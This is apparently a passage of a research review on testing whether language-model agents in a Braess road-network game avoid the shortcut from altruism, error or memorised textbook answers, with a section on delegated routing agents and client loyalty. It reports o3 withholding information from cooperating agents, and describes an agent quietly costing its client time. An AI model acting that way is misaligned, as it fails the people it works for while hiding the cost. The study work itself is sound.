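An experimenter can separate most of these explanations by keeping the agent's own costs fixed and changing only whether its choice affects anyone else. Suppose the prompt states that 17 people have already committed to the shortcut route and that the agent will now choose once. The agent pays 360 points on the shortcut route and 390 on either outer route, as in the selfish equilibrium.

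In the harm version, the prompt adds that the other drivers' payoffs depend on their travel costs, so the agent can take an outer route and give up 30 points to save the others 170 points in total, or 10 each.

In the no-harm version, the prompt adds that each of the other drivers receives 40 points regardless of their travel costs. Congestion and the agent's own costs are unchanged, but avoiding the shortcut no longer helps anyone. An agent that avoids the shortcut in the harm version and takes it in the no-harm version is responding to the effect on others, with an altruism weight of at least about 0.18.

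As a useful check, a split version has eight of the others committed to O-L-D and nine to O-R-D, with their payoffs again depending on their travel costs. Even an impartial agent should now take the shortcut, because the 110 points it saves exceed the 90 the others lose.

The table shows what each explanation predicts when the prompt gives the costs but no goal.

| Explanation | Harm version | No-harm version | Split version |
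|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and accurate | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Altruism weight above 0.18 | Avoids | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Miscalculation | Depends on the error | Same as harm version | Depends on the error |
| Fear of congestion | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids less |
| Random choice | Avoids two-thirds of the time | Same | Same |
| Conditional cooperation | Shortcut | Shortcut | Avoids |
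| Reasoning about copies | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |

Because the other drivers have already chosen, a selfish agent that reasons about copies of itself would take the shortcut in every case. If a selfish agent avoids the shortcut only when the other drivers are undecided copies of the same model, reasoning about copies is a likely cause.

Real agents will probably mix several of these patterns. Suppose an agent avoids the shortcut in 45% of calls in the harm version and 30% in the no-harm version. Something other than concern for the others produced the 30%, so only the 15-percentage-point difference is evidence of altruism. Reporting only the 45% would make the agent look three times as altruistic.

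The experimenter can also vary the size of the harm. If only *k* of the 17 people have payoffs that depend on their travel costs, then when the agent avoids the shortcut, it saves them 10*k* points in total and loses 30 itself. An impartial agent should start avoiding the shortcut once *k* passes three, and an agent with an altruism weight of 0.5 once *k* passes six. If the agent avoids the shortcut equally often at every *k* from 0 to 17, it isn't weighing the harm, whatever that rate is.

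Both versions mention the other drivers' payoffs, which may lead an agent to think about them when it otherwise wouldn't. Since this mention appears in both versions, it can't by itself produce the difference between them, but the results may overstate how often the agent considers other drivers in an ordinary prompt. Using several wordings of each version would guard against results that depend on one particular sentence.

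#### Checking the arithmetic

To test for miscalculation, the experimenter can ask the agent to state the cost of each route before it chooses. An agent that answers 360 for the shortcut and 390 for each of the other two routes, and still avoids the shortcut, has not misjudged its own costs. It may still misjudge the effect on others, so the experimenter should also ask what each of the other drivers' costs would be if the agent took the shortcut and if it did not.

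The questions can change the choice, though. Working out the costs may show a confused agent that the shortcut has the lower cost, and a question about other drivers may suggest that the experimenter wants it to consider them. Half of the calls should therefore omit the questions. If agents avoid the shortcut much less often when they have to state their own costs first, much of the original avoidance was probably error.

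#### Changing the instructions

The experimenter should run each version with at least three instructions: a neutral one that describes the game without setting a goal, a selfish one that tells the agent to minimise its own cost, and a group-minded one that tells it to minimise the total cost of all drivers.

In the harm version, the only correct response to the group-minded instruction is to avoid the shortcut. An agent that takes it anyway has either failed to work out the harm or ignored the instruction. If that agent also takes the shortcut under the neutral instruction, this is poor evidence of selfishness, because it may not have understood that avoiding the shortcut would help anyone. If an agent keeps avoiding the shortcut at the same rate under the selfish instruction, the avoidance is more likely to be error than altruism, although the agent could care enough about others to disobey.

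If the agent avoids the shortcut only when told to help the group, it has shown that it can follow the instruction, but the concern for others came from the person who wrote the prompt.

These tests need few calls because each call is a complete game. Testing three versions with three instructions each, at 80 calls per combination, takes 720 calls, as many as a single 40-round game with 18 agents. With 80 calls per condition, a difference of 25 percentage points between two conditions would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but smaller differences would need more calls.

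### What language models do in other social dilemmas

No published study appears to have run this paired test on a Braess network. Studies of other games have measured whether language models help others, and they give some idea of what to expect.

#### Prompted altruism

The effect of instructions is the oldest and best-established finding. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) assigned GPT-3.5 one of five roles, such as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless equities trader, and had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. Across 32,400 observations, the model gave or cooperated most in the altruistic and cooperative roles and least in the competitive and selfish roles, with a control role in between. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and only three of the study's ten hypotheses received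 convincing support, but one of those was that the model would cooperate more in the altruistic and cooperative roles than in the selfish and competitive ones.

Phelps and Russell also describe a choice that resembles the harm version. In an experiment on people by Charness and Rabin, which Horton later adapted for GPT-3, a player could keep 600 units and leave another player 300, or keep 500 and leave the other 700. To prefer the generous option, a player needs an altruism weight above 100/400, or 0.25, compared with 0.18 on the road. Horton found that telling the model to care only about its own payoff made it tend to choose the selfish option, although such prompts had no effect on older versions.

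The setting can also act as an instruction. Phelps and Russell report that Lorè and Heydari had GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma in four social contexts. Its cooperation was at the maximum when the prompt described two friends talking and at the minimum in the other three. A road network has associations with traffic rules and courtesy, so an experimenter should repeat the paired test with the same costs and no mention of driving.

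#### Selfish instructions and stronger reasoning

Newer models follow selfish instructions closely in one-round games. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash chose the selfish action almost every time. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but contributed in only about one in five decisions in a three-player public goods game.

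The paper's introduction cites earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Its own results don't support reasoning as the explanation for defection, because Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning mode on or off, and Qwen3-30B, a non-reasoning model, also defected. The clearer divide was between GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, and the rest, but with only one older model, it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

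For the road network, these results suggest that a recent model given the GPT-4o drivers' instructions would take the shortcut in a single round. They don't show that the model has no concern for others, because the instructions were selfish and helping required a large sacrifice relative to the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, a player who cooperated gave up one point to give the other player two. In their public goods game, a player who cooperated gave up half a point to give two others half a point each. Cooperating in either game requires an altruism weight above 0.5, so a model with a weight of 0.3 would defect in both and still avoid the shortcut in the harm version.

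Tewolde and colleagues also show that selfish agents readily cooperate when it benefits them. On a scale where 0% is the average payoff under universal defection and 100% is the average payoff under universal cooperation, payoffs rose from 7% to 59% when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. The models most often justified their choices by citing their own payoffs and strategic equilibrium. The high cooperation rates that Affonso found for some recent models also came from a repeated game, so they are not evidence of altruism either.

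#### Concern that ends with the last round

Yao and colleagues studied why agents running on Gemini Pro do not reach the equilibrium in two repeated games. In one, agents bid for shares of a resource. Two identical agents each bid 0.5 in equilibrium and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, their shares stay the same and each earns 0.9.

Agents moved to the equilibrium when told to maximise their payoff for the current round only. When given ten rounds and a strategy for cooperating, they cut their bids and approached the best joint outcome. The cooperative prompt explained that everyone gains from lower bids, suggested a low bid as a signal and recommended punishing anyone who took advantage. Because the agents had such detailed advice to follow, their lower bids are better evidence of obedience than of concern for the other bidder.

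In the second game, two firms choose how much to produce, and each unit one firm produces lowers the other's profit. Yao and colleagues used the quantities to estimate how much weight each agent gave to the other's profit, on the same scale as the altruism weight. In one run, both agents started at the equilibrium of five units each, with a weight of 0. By round 5, both had cut production to 3.75 units, the joint optimum, with a weight of 1. The weight then fell to 0.6 in round 9 and to 0 in round 10, the final round.

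Reciprocity explains this better than the altruism that Yao and colleagues describe as fading toward the end, because an agent that cared about the other firm would have as much reason to hold back in round 10 as in round 5. In a separate test, the estimated weight also dropped to 0 as soon as the researchers made the other firm overproduce. They calculated the weight from the quantities alone, so an agent that produced too little by mistake would also appear altruistic.

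The last-round test applies directly to the 18-driver network, since a driver who avoids the shortcut out of concern for others should still avoid it in round 40. The bidders' cooperation may not appear there, because drivers have to divide themselves between routes and bidders don't.

#### Sacrifice in a simulated city

Li and colleagues make the strongest claim of unprompted altruism. They placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50 residents. A resident's reward depended on how full its block was and peaked at 1 when the block was half full. In each round, agents could stay or move, and the researchers classified every move by its effect on the mover's reward and on the total reward.

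Under the main prompt, 53.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves raised the total without benefiting the mover, as did 51.9% of DeepSeek-R1's and 31.2% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. The share was 0.3% for o1-mini and zero for o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that some models are inherently altruistic and others selfish by default.

The models differ strikingly, but the percentages overstate the evidence for sacrifice because they combine moves that lowered the mover's own reward with moves that did not. They may also rest on few decisions, since the published shares for Gemini match seven altruistic moves out of 13. The prompt defined the collective reward and asked agents to consider it alongside their own when explaining their choice. A shorter prompt that dropped this request but still defined the collective reward gave similar results, with 51.5% for Gemini and 48.1% for DeepSeek-R1.

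Two of the published reasoning logs come close to a paired test. A DeepSeek-R1 agent accepted a cut in its own reward from 0.98 to 0.96 because the move raised the city's total by 1.40, so the other residents gained 1.42. An o1-mini agent faced nearly the same trade in reverse and moved to raise its own reward from 0.96 to 0.98, although by its own figures this reduced the others' total reward by 1.46. The two models made opposite choices, though in both cases each point the agent gave up would be worth about 70 points to the others.

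Very little altruism is needed to explain the DeepSeek agent's move. A weight of 0.02 is enough, and a driver with that weight would still take the shortcut in every version of the paired test. One round after the sacrifice, the agent's reward was 1.00, higher than before it moved, so a selfish agent that looked one step ahead could have made the same choice.

The city's best arrangement puts 25 residents in every block, where each gets the maximum reward and nobody gains by leaving. Agents need to find that arrangement, but unlike drivers who avoid the shortcut in a Braess network, they don't have to keep resisting a private gain.

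#### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied agents that could help one another without sacrifice. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information was free, and the researchers prompted every agent to maximise the group's revenue. They ran each of eight models five times and compared the number of completed tasks with the number under perfect play.

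Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that number, o3-mini 50% and o3 17%. To find out whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, the result was 15%. The researchers conclude that o3 was withholding information.

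That conclusion is less certain because automating the requests cut o3-mini's score from 50% to 17%. A willing agent should do at least as well when others ask for everything they need. The constant requests may have overwhelmed some agents or changed how they interpreted the task, so the low scores may not measure unwillingness alone.

For road networks, the study's method is more useful than its scores. Committing the other 17 drivers to their routes removes the need to predict or coordinate, just as automating one side of the exchange does. The experimenter can also let the agent help without losing extra points by lowering the fixed segments from 210 to 180 points. In the harm version, every route then takes 360 points from the agent, and avoiding the shortcut still saves the others 170. If the agent rarely avoids the shortcut even then, it shows no sign of caring about the others, and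 testing how many points it would give up for them would be of little use.

o3 gained nothing by withholding information, so selfishness doesn't explain why it did so. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled its output. Likewise, an agent in a Braess network that takes the shortcut when it would lose nothing by avoiding it may be indifferent to the others, competitive or following a habit.

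### Whether to trust the agents' reasons

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models and predicts that the two will diverge, partly because the models learn from human writing. A route-choosing agent's written reasoning counts as a stated preference, so an experimenter needs to decide how much weight to give it.

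There is a good case for collecting agents' reasoning, because it can expose errors that the choice alone would hide, such as a wrong traffic count. Reasoning can also match behaviour. Yadav and colleagues examined 8,807 private thoughts and found explicit talk of withholding or leverage in 39.3% of those from o3, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4, which answered automated requests almost perfectly. They acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may rationalise its choice instead of determining it, but argue that patterns this consistent capture something real.

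General statements about altruism are much less useful. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) had 24 models rate their own altruism and make forced choices between two options. The average self-rating was 77.5% of the maximum, while the models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. All 24 models also associated altruism with positive ideas, but the strength of that association didn't predict how altruistically they chose.

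The prompt can also supply the wording of an agent's reason. Li and colleagues gave their agents a sample answer in which the agent compares two rewards, names what it values and then states its choice. The o1-mini agent's statement that it valued its personal satisfaction follows this pattern closely. The sample answer presents the choice as expressing a value, so an agent that was guessing or following a habit had little opportunity to say so.

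Interpreting thousands of explanations usually requires another model, which adds a source of error. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to interpret the agents' reasoning, although it was also one of the models they studied and had the highest share of altruistic moves. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2, also one of their test subjects. GPT-5.2 almost never found misunderstood rules among the agents' reasons, but that doesn't rule out misunderstanding, because an agent that has misread the rules wouldn't give the misreading as a reason.

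Stated reasons are therefore better for finding mistakes than for proving altruism. If an agent writes that it avoided the shortcut to spare the other drivers, researchers can check this with the no-harm version, in which its choice can't affect them. If it avoids the shortcut just as often there, the stated reason doesn't explain its behaviour.

In the Braess experiment, Goodyear and colleagues give eight summaries of agents' reasoning for the network with the shortcut, and none mentions lowering the other drivers' costs. Eight explanations from agents given a selfish instruction can't rule out altruism, but they give no reason to believe that concern for others kept GPT-4o off the shortcut.

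## Testing whether agents recall a textbook answer

A language model that plays the 18-driver network may have been trained on texts that describe the paradox and its outcome. It can then choose a route by recall, repeating an answer from those texts instead of working it out from the stated costs. An agent may therefore take the shortcut without having worked out that it is the dominant choice, or avoid it without any concern for the other drivers.

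People can also recall a textbook answer. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, cite research in which economics students were more likely to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. But a model trained on a large share of published writing is more likely to know about Braess's paradox than a laboratory volunteer is.

### What a model could have read

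The paradox is a standard textbook example, and the costs of the 18-driver version have been public since 2009. The prompt that Goodyear and colleagues adapted from the instructions for human participants describes the usual map without naming the paradox.

Their own paper includes the prompt and identifies the shortcut as the equilibrium route. The paper came out after the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that they tested, so it can't have influenced their results, but newer models may have trained on it.

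Texts about the paradox teach two different lessons. *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) gives the standard account, in which every rational driver follows the equilibrium and the added road slows them all down. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) uses Braess's six-car example to test a program that recommends routes for the good of the whole group. The program sends no cars over the added road.

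A model could recall that selfish drivers take the shortcut, or that the shortcut is harmful and drivers should avoid it. Counting the drivers on the shortcut can't distinguish recall from calculation, because calculation also leads selfish agents to take the shortcut and altruistic ones to avoid it.

The GPT-4o agents used the shortcut much more in some history formats than in others, so it's unlikely that they simply gave one memorized answer after reading the rules. Recall may still have mattered in some formats. In the two trials where nearly all the agents seem to have taken the shortcut from the first round, they may have compared the costs or recalled the equilibrium.

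No published study appears to have tested directly whether agents recall the textbook answer on a Braess network. The experiments on memorised games described below all use simpler games, mostly with two players and without a road network.

### Asking what the model recognises

The easiest test is to show a model the rules and ask whether it knows the problem. Barrie and Törnberg did this with a game that other researchers had used to study how conventions emerge among language-model agents. Two players each pick an option, and both gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't.

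Barrie and Törnberg gave these rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked what existing theory the game resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the whole group would end up. Most models recognised a coordination game and named the best move, but fewer predicted the final outcome. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the conventions might simply reflect the models' training data.

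However, a model can answer the last two questions correctly without recall. A reader who sees that matching earns 100 points can work out that a successful choice is worth repeating. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) also points out that a model may recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally, without adding assumptions from its training.

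On a Braess network, it is more revealing to ask whether the drivers would be better off without the link. They would be when the fixed segments cost 210 points, but not when they cost 300, as the calculation below shows. A model that names Braess's paradox and answers yes in both cases has recognised the network without taking the numbers into account. The experimenter should ask this in calls separate from the game, since the question could remind an agent of the textbook answer.

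If the agents already explain their choices, the experimenter can also search the explanations for "Braess", "paradox" or "price of anarchy". Goodyear and colleagues give eight summaries of reasoning for the network with the shortcut, and none mentions the paradox. This is only weak evidence against recall, because the summaries cover so few choices and a model can use what it has read without naming it. A mention wouldn't prove recall, since an agent can name the paradox and then compare the costs correctly.

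*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses agents' explanations and choices in repeated prisoner's dilemmas to argue that models reason instead of memorising. Its evidence includes the many situations agents faced that no earlier tournament could have contained, and the recognisably different styles in which different models played. Differences in style would be weak evidence of reasoning in a Braess network, where two models could behave differently because they had learned different lessons from the same literature.

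### Disguising the network

#### New names

If a model recalls the published network by its labels, new labels should change its choices. Goodyear and colleagues relabelled the middle points to reduce label bias but ran only the new version, so the relabelling does not test recall. Even if they had run both versions, a difference could have come from a preference for routes through one letter rather than from recall.

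Using several sets of random labels helps average out such preferences. Affonso drew the option labels for each trial from six pairs of neutral letters and shuffled the order of the options. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) took a similar precaution in a 100-round game. Its prompt never named the dilemma or mentioned a prison, and the models answered B for blue or Y for yellow. These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure recall without a matching version that uses the familiar names. Affonso also planned versions with different cover stories but did not run them at scale.

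Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared familiar and altered versions of two games. They tested several Claude Sonnet models, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma and 24 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Most pairings played each game five times. In one version of the dilemma, the researchers kept the payoffs but renamed the two actions "stag" and "hare". Those names come from the stag hunt, another well-known game where both players do best if they cooperate to hunt the stag.

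The stronger models' play remained largely stable under the new names, but Mistral Large became less consistent and took longer to adapt to its opponents. The result was similar when the researchers rearranged the names in rock-paper-scissors so that scissors beat rock. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 stayed fairly steady, while Mistral Large and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek R1 became more erratic.

The reversed names are a harder test than random letters because they suggest the wrong textbook answer. A model that plays equally well with them is probably using the stated payoffs. If it plays worse, it may have relied on memory, or the names may just have confused it.

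#### A new story

Renaming the points leaves a road map that a model may still recognise. The experimenter can remove the roads by describing 18 people who each have a computing job that must pass through two stages:

- For the first stage, server A takes 10 seconds for every job sent to it, and server B always takes 210 seconds.
- For the second stage, server C always takes 210 seconds, and server D takes 10 seconds for every job sent to it.

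At first, the rules allow only two combinations, A then C or B then D, which match the outer routes. Later, the experimenter also allows A then D, which matches the shortcut route. The costs are the same as in the 18-driver network, but there is no map, and a rule change replaces the added link.

Some models may still recognise the paradox in this disguise, because similar versions have already been published. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (2025) presents it as six packets of data crossing a computer network, and cites a 1990 version with queues. Barrie and Törnberg also doubt that unusual symbols would stop a model from recognising the general structure of a game.

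The experimenter should therefore also ask the recognition question about the disguised version. If a model names the paradox in 90% of calls about roads but 10% of calls about servers, the disguise has mostly worked. If it names the paradox equally often in both, similar choices in the two versions are weak evidence about whether it is recalling the answer.

A new story can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to memory. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares canonical, moralised and risk-focused instructions for a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoff matrix, and finds that the wording affects cooperation and payoffs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Lorè and Heydari's study of social contexts, GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the setting, while LLaMa-2 and GPT-4 were better at reasoning about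 the game's structure.

Stating payoffs as numbers can also change what models choose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down. Averaged over 14 models, equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points and choices that were best for the group fell by 10.6. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas that gave only the payoffs, the vast majority of models chose the equilibrium. The numbers may have led the models to recall game theory, or may have made their own interests easier to see. The prompts for the 18-driver network state every cost, so they could have either effect.

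The server version should still mention 17 other people and state that their payoffs depend on how long their jobs take. If the story replaced the people with anonymous packets, agents might take the shortcut more often because nobody seemed to be harmed, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the agents no longer recalled the textbook answer.

#### A new shape

The experimenter can also keep the road scenario but change the network, for example by splitting one fixed segment into two shorter ones or making the outer routes unequal. Suppose O-R costs 230 points while L-D still costs 210. Without the link, the equilibrium has ten drivers on O-L-D and eight on O-R-D, and both routes cost 310. With the link, the shortcut is still dominant and each driver's cost rises to 360, so the Braess paradox remains. An agent that says drivers will split evenly without the link is either repeating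 the answer for the symmetric version or hasn't checked the costs.

### Changing the costs so that the familiar answer is wrong

Disguising the problem is meant to stop the model from recognising it. Changing the costs works even if the model recognises the problem, because the recalled answer is no longer correct.

Suppose the experimenter keeps the map but raises the charge for each fixed segment from 210 to 300 points. Without the link, nine drivers take each route and each driver loses 90 + 300 = 390 points. With the link, the shortcut saves a driver at least 120 points whatever the others do, so selfish drivers all take it and each loses 180 + 180 = 360 points. The link now makes everyone 30 points better off, so the network is no longer a Braess network. The link stops being harmful once the charge for each fixed segment reaches 270 points. If all 18 agents follow the textbook answer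 at 300 points, avoiding the shortcut and splitting evenly over the outer routes, each loses 390 points instead of 360.

With fixed segments at 300 points, however, an agent may still have an altruistic reason to avoid the shortcut. If the other 17 drivers are all on it, an agent that moves to an outer route loses 120 points and saves the others 170 in total. It will move if its altruism weight is above 120/170, or about 0.71. The social optimum has 12 drivers on the shortcut and six off it, with an average of 350 points per driver. Above 350 points per fixed segment, even an impartial agent has no reason to avoid the shortcut, so a third version at 400 points makes the test clearer.

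| | Fixed segments at 210 | At 300 | At 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver's cost without the link | 300 | 390 | 490 |
| Each driver's cost if all take the shortcut | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Drivers on the shortcut at the optimum | 2 to 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Loss to a lone avoider | 30 | 120 | 220 |
| Total saving to the other 17 | 170 | 170 | 170 |

The shortcut is the selfish choice in all three versions, so none of them can be used to detect an agent that just recites "selfish drivers take the shortcut". To detect such an agent, the experimenter can return the fixed segments to 210 points and charge 220 points for using the link. The shortcut route then costs at least 20 points more than either outer route, whatever the others do, so even a selfish driver should avoid it.

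#### Which patterns point to recall

These versions are easiest to interpret in the paired test's single-choice set-up, where the other 17 people are already on the shortcut. The table shows what an agent would do in each case.

| Basis for the choice | Fixed segments at 210 | At 300 | At 400 | At 210, with a 220-point link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish calculation | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut | Avoids |
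| Altruism weight from 0.2 to 0.7 | Avoids | Shortcut | Shortcut | Avoids |
| Altruism weight from 0.75 to 1 | Avoids | Avoids | Shortcut | Avoids |
| Recall that the shortcut is harmful | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| Recall that selfish drivers take it | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut |

The 210-point and 300-point versions alone can give some evidence of how an agent chooses its route. An agent that avoids the shortcut at 210 and takes it at 300 is probably weighing its own loss against the benefit to others. If it avoids the shortcut in both, it may be recalling a warning about the paradox, or it may give great weight to the benefit to others. If it takes the shortcut in both, it may be calculating selfishly or recalling the equilibrium. An agent that takes the shortcut at 210 and avoids it at 300 has probably made a mistake, because it gives up more by avoiding the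 shortcut at 300 and helps the others no more than it would at 210.

An agent that tends to avoid congestion could also ignore the costs and avoid the shortcut in all four versions, without having read anything about Braess. Running the same costs with the server story helps to distinguish this tendency from recall. If an agent avoids the shortcut at 400 points in 60% of calls about roads but only 10% of calls about servers, recall is a plausible cause. If it avoids the shortcut equally often in both and doesn't recognise the server version, a general tendency to avoid crowded routes is more likely.

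Four sets of costs and two stories, with 80 calls for each combination, come to 640 calls, fewer than one 40-round game.

#### Side effects of new numbers

The higher costs require a larger endowment. With the usual 400 points, a lone avoider in the 300-point version would end the round at −80, and a model might respond to the negative number itself. Giving agents 600 points in every version, including the original, keeps all payoffs in this test positive.

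Models can also play differently when only the size of the numbers changes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes prisoner's dilemmas in which researchers multiplied every penalty by the same factor, which leaves the best choices unchanged. A factor of 0.1 still consistently led to higher overall penalties. With a Vietnamese prompt at that scale, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misunderstand the units and tried to maximise its penalties.

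Doubling every cost and the endowment is a useful control in the road network. The congestible segments then cost 20 points per driver and the fixed ones 420, but the best route stays the same. If agents choose differently under this control, some of the change in their choices at 300 or 400 points may also come from the size of the numbers.

### How models respond when payoffs change

Evidence from simpler games suggests that models often adjust to new payoffs, but not always fully. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, every model tested was on average more selfish when the payoffs were harsher than in the conventional version and more cooperative when they were milder. A model that had only memorised "always defect" would have played the same way under both sets of payoffs. Play also varied with the language of the prompt.

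Georgousis and colleagues went further and changed which answer was correct, replacing the prisoner's dilemma payoffs with those of the stag hunt, where defection is no longer dominant and both players do best by cooperating. Many models moved towards cooperation, though some took several rounds. Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1, which had often defected against copies of themselves in the original game, remained more cautious and often missed the higher payoff. They may have carried over the answer from the prisoner's dilemma. But defecting is also the safe choice in the stag hunt when a player doubts its partner will cooperate, so caution would explain the result equally well.

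Georgousis and colleagues' change to rock-paper-scissors is closer to the 300-point network, because the game looks the same but the familiar answer is wrong. They tripled the points at stake when rock meets paper, which moves the equilibrium from choosing each action a third of the time to choosing scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. They report that many models stayed close to an even mix. These models may have recalled the standard advice, or they may have chosen evenly because they couldn't calculate the new mix. A version with unfamiliar action names and the same payoffs could help distinguish these explanations, but when the researchers changed both names and payoffs, they used the rearranged names, which contradict what a model has learned and can cause errors of their own.

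Calculating the best route in the altered road network is much easier than calculating a mix of three actions. If the other 17 drivers have committed to the shortcut, the agent only has to compare two sums, so a strong model's mistake is less likely to be an arithmetic error. Most of the models that Georgousis and colleagues tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may adjust more reliably.

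#### Drawing the costs at random

A model may also learn about the altered versions once researchers publish them. Random costs offer longer-lasting protection. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses repeated two-player games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. *CHBench* (2025) combines four classic games with 11 randomly generated ones. It also claims that the classic games can't leak from training data, because each is a class of games rather than a specific instance. That reasoning fails for the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant in every instance, so a model needs to remember only one answer.

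For the road network, the experimenter could draw the fixed cost *F* between 190 and 400 points and the charge for the link *t* between 0 and 220. If the other 17 drivers have committed to the shortcut, it costs the agent 360 + *t*, while an outer route costs 180 + *F*. A selfish agent should therefore take the shortcut only when

*t* < *F* − 180.

The experimenter can tell the agent to minimise its own cost, then check whether its choices change at this boundary. An agent that always gives the same answer will be wrong in many of the networks, whichever textbook lesson it has learned. An agent whose choices change at the boundary is using the stated costs, even if it also recognises the map and names Braess's paradox.

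## When agents drive for people and share one model

A driver who avoids the shortcut to help others gives up their own time. When a delegated routing agent does the same, it gives up the time of its client, the person it is choosing a route for. If the agent avoids the shortcut while the other 17 drivers take it, the client loses 390 points instead of 360 and the agent loses nothing. The agent's choice may then be disloyal to the client, even though it looks altruistic towards the other drivers.

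### What an agent owes its client

A client who asks for the quickest route is in effect asking for the shortcut, because it is quickest whatever the other drivers do. An agent therefore can't justify avoiding it by saying the traffic is uncertain. Avoiding it loses the client at least 30 points a round, or 1,200 over 40 rounds, and a client who sees only the travel time of the route taken can't easily notice the loss. On this view, the agent has no right to give up the client's time, however much the other drivers gain.

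Some clients would approve of the gift, because anyone with an altruism weight above 0.18 would rather lose 30 points than make the other drivers lose 170. Loyalty and altruism conflict only if the agent is more generous than its client. But the agent can't tell how altruistic a client is from a request for a route, so it would have to ask.

The argument for avoiding the shortcut starts from the client's own interest. If all 18 agents are loyal in the narrow sense, every client loses 360 points. If all 18 avoid the shortcut and split evenly, every client loses 300. Each client therefore has a selfish reason to want an agreement that binds all the agents, but also to want their own agent to be the only exception, because they would then lose only 190.

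An agreement that takes effect only if all 18 clients sign removes that second temptation. When 17 have signed, the last client chooses between 300 points with the agreement and 360 without it, where lower is better. If somebody else refuses, a client loses nothing by having signed. A loyal agent should therefore advise its client to sign. Once the agreement takes effect, the agent avoids the shortcut because its client agreed to avoid it.

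Smaller agreements can also benefit the people who sign them. If eight clients sign and their agents split evenly over the outer routes, each signer loses 350 points, 10 fewer than in the selfish equilibrium. The ten drivers who don't sign lose only 280 each, so they get most of the benefit.

A company that supplies several of the agents could arrange this without asking anyone to sign an agreement. If five of the 18 drivers were its clients, it could send one over each of the two outer routes every day, at 380 points, and the other three over the shortcut, at 340. If the clients take turns, they average 356. With four clients or fewer, the company can't improve on 360. With five, it still slows two clients every day to benefit the other three, so it also needs the clients' consent.

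### People who let machines choose for them

Experiments on delegation in other dilemmas give some idea of what people ask their agents to do. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of experimental money. The group had ten rounds to pay at least 120 units into a common account. If it failed, each member had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept.

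Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves. When each person chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it. When people adjusted a program's rules, seven of eight did. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program works as a commitment device, because a person who has set it beforehand can't cut their contributions after a disappointing round.

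They also cite experiments in which delegation made people less generous. In one, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people could have someone else decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to pick the delegates who gave least, and could then shift the blame to them.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with 460 people in groups of four. Each group had a target of 80 units and faced a 50% risk of loss if it failed. Each group played twice, and people could reprogram their agents before the second game, which they had not expected.

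People who delegated contributed something in more rounds than people who played directly, but their groups shared the burden less equally. When each contribution had to be 0, 2 or 4 units, the delegating groups exceeded the target in the first game, averaging 91.8 units, and came close to it in the second, averaging 79.9. When people could also contribute 1 or 3 units, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, a significantly higher share than among delegating groups. Terrucha and colleagues attribute the delegates' failures to a lack of precision, since a program fixed in advance can't make the small corrections that a person makes in the last rounds.

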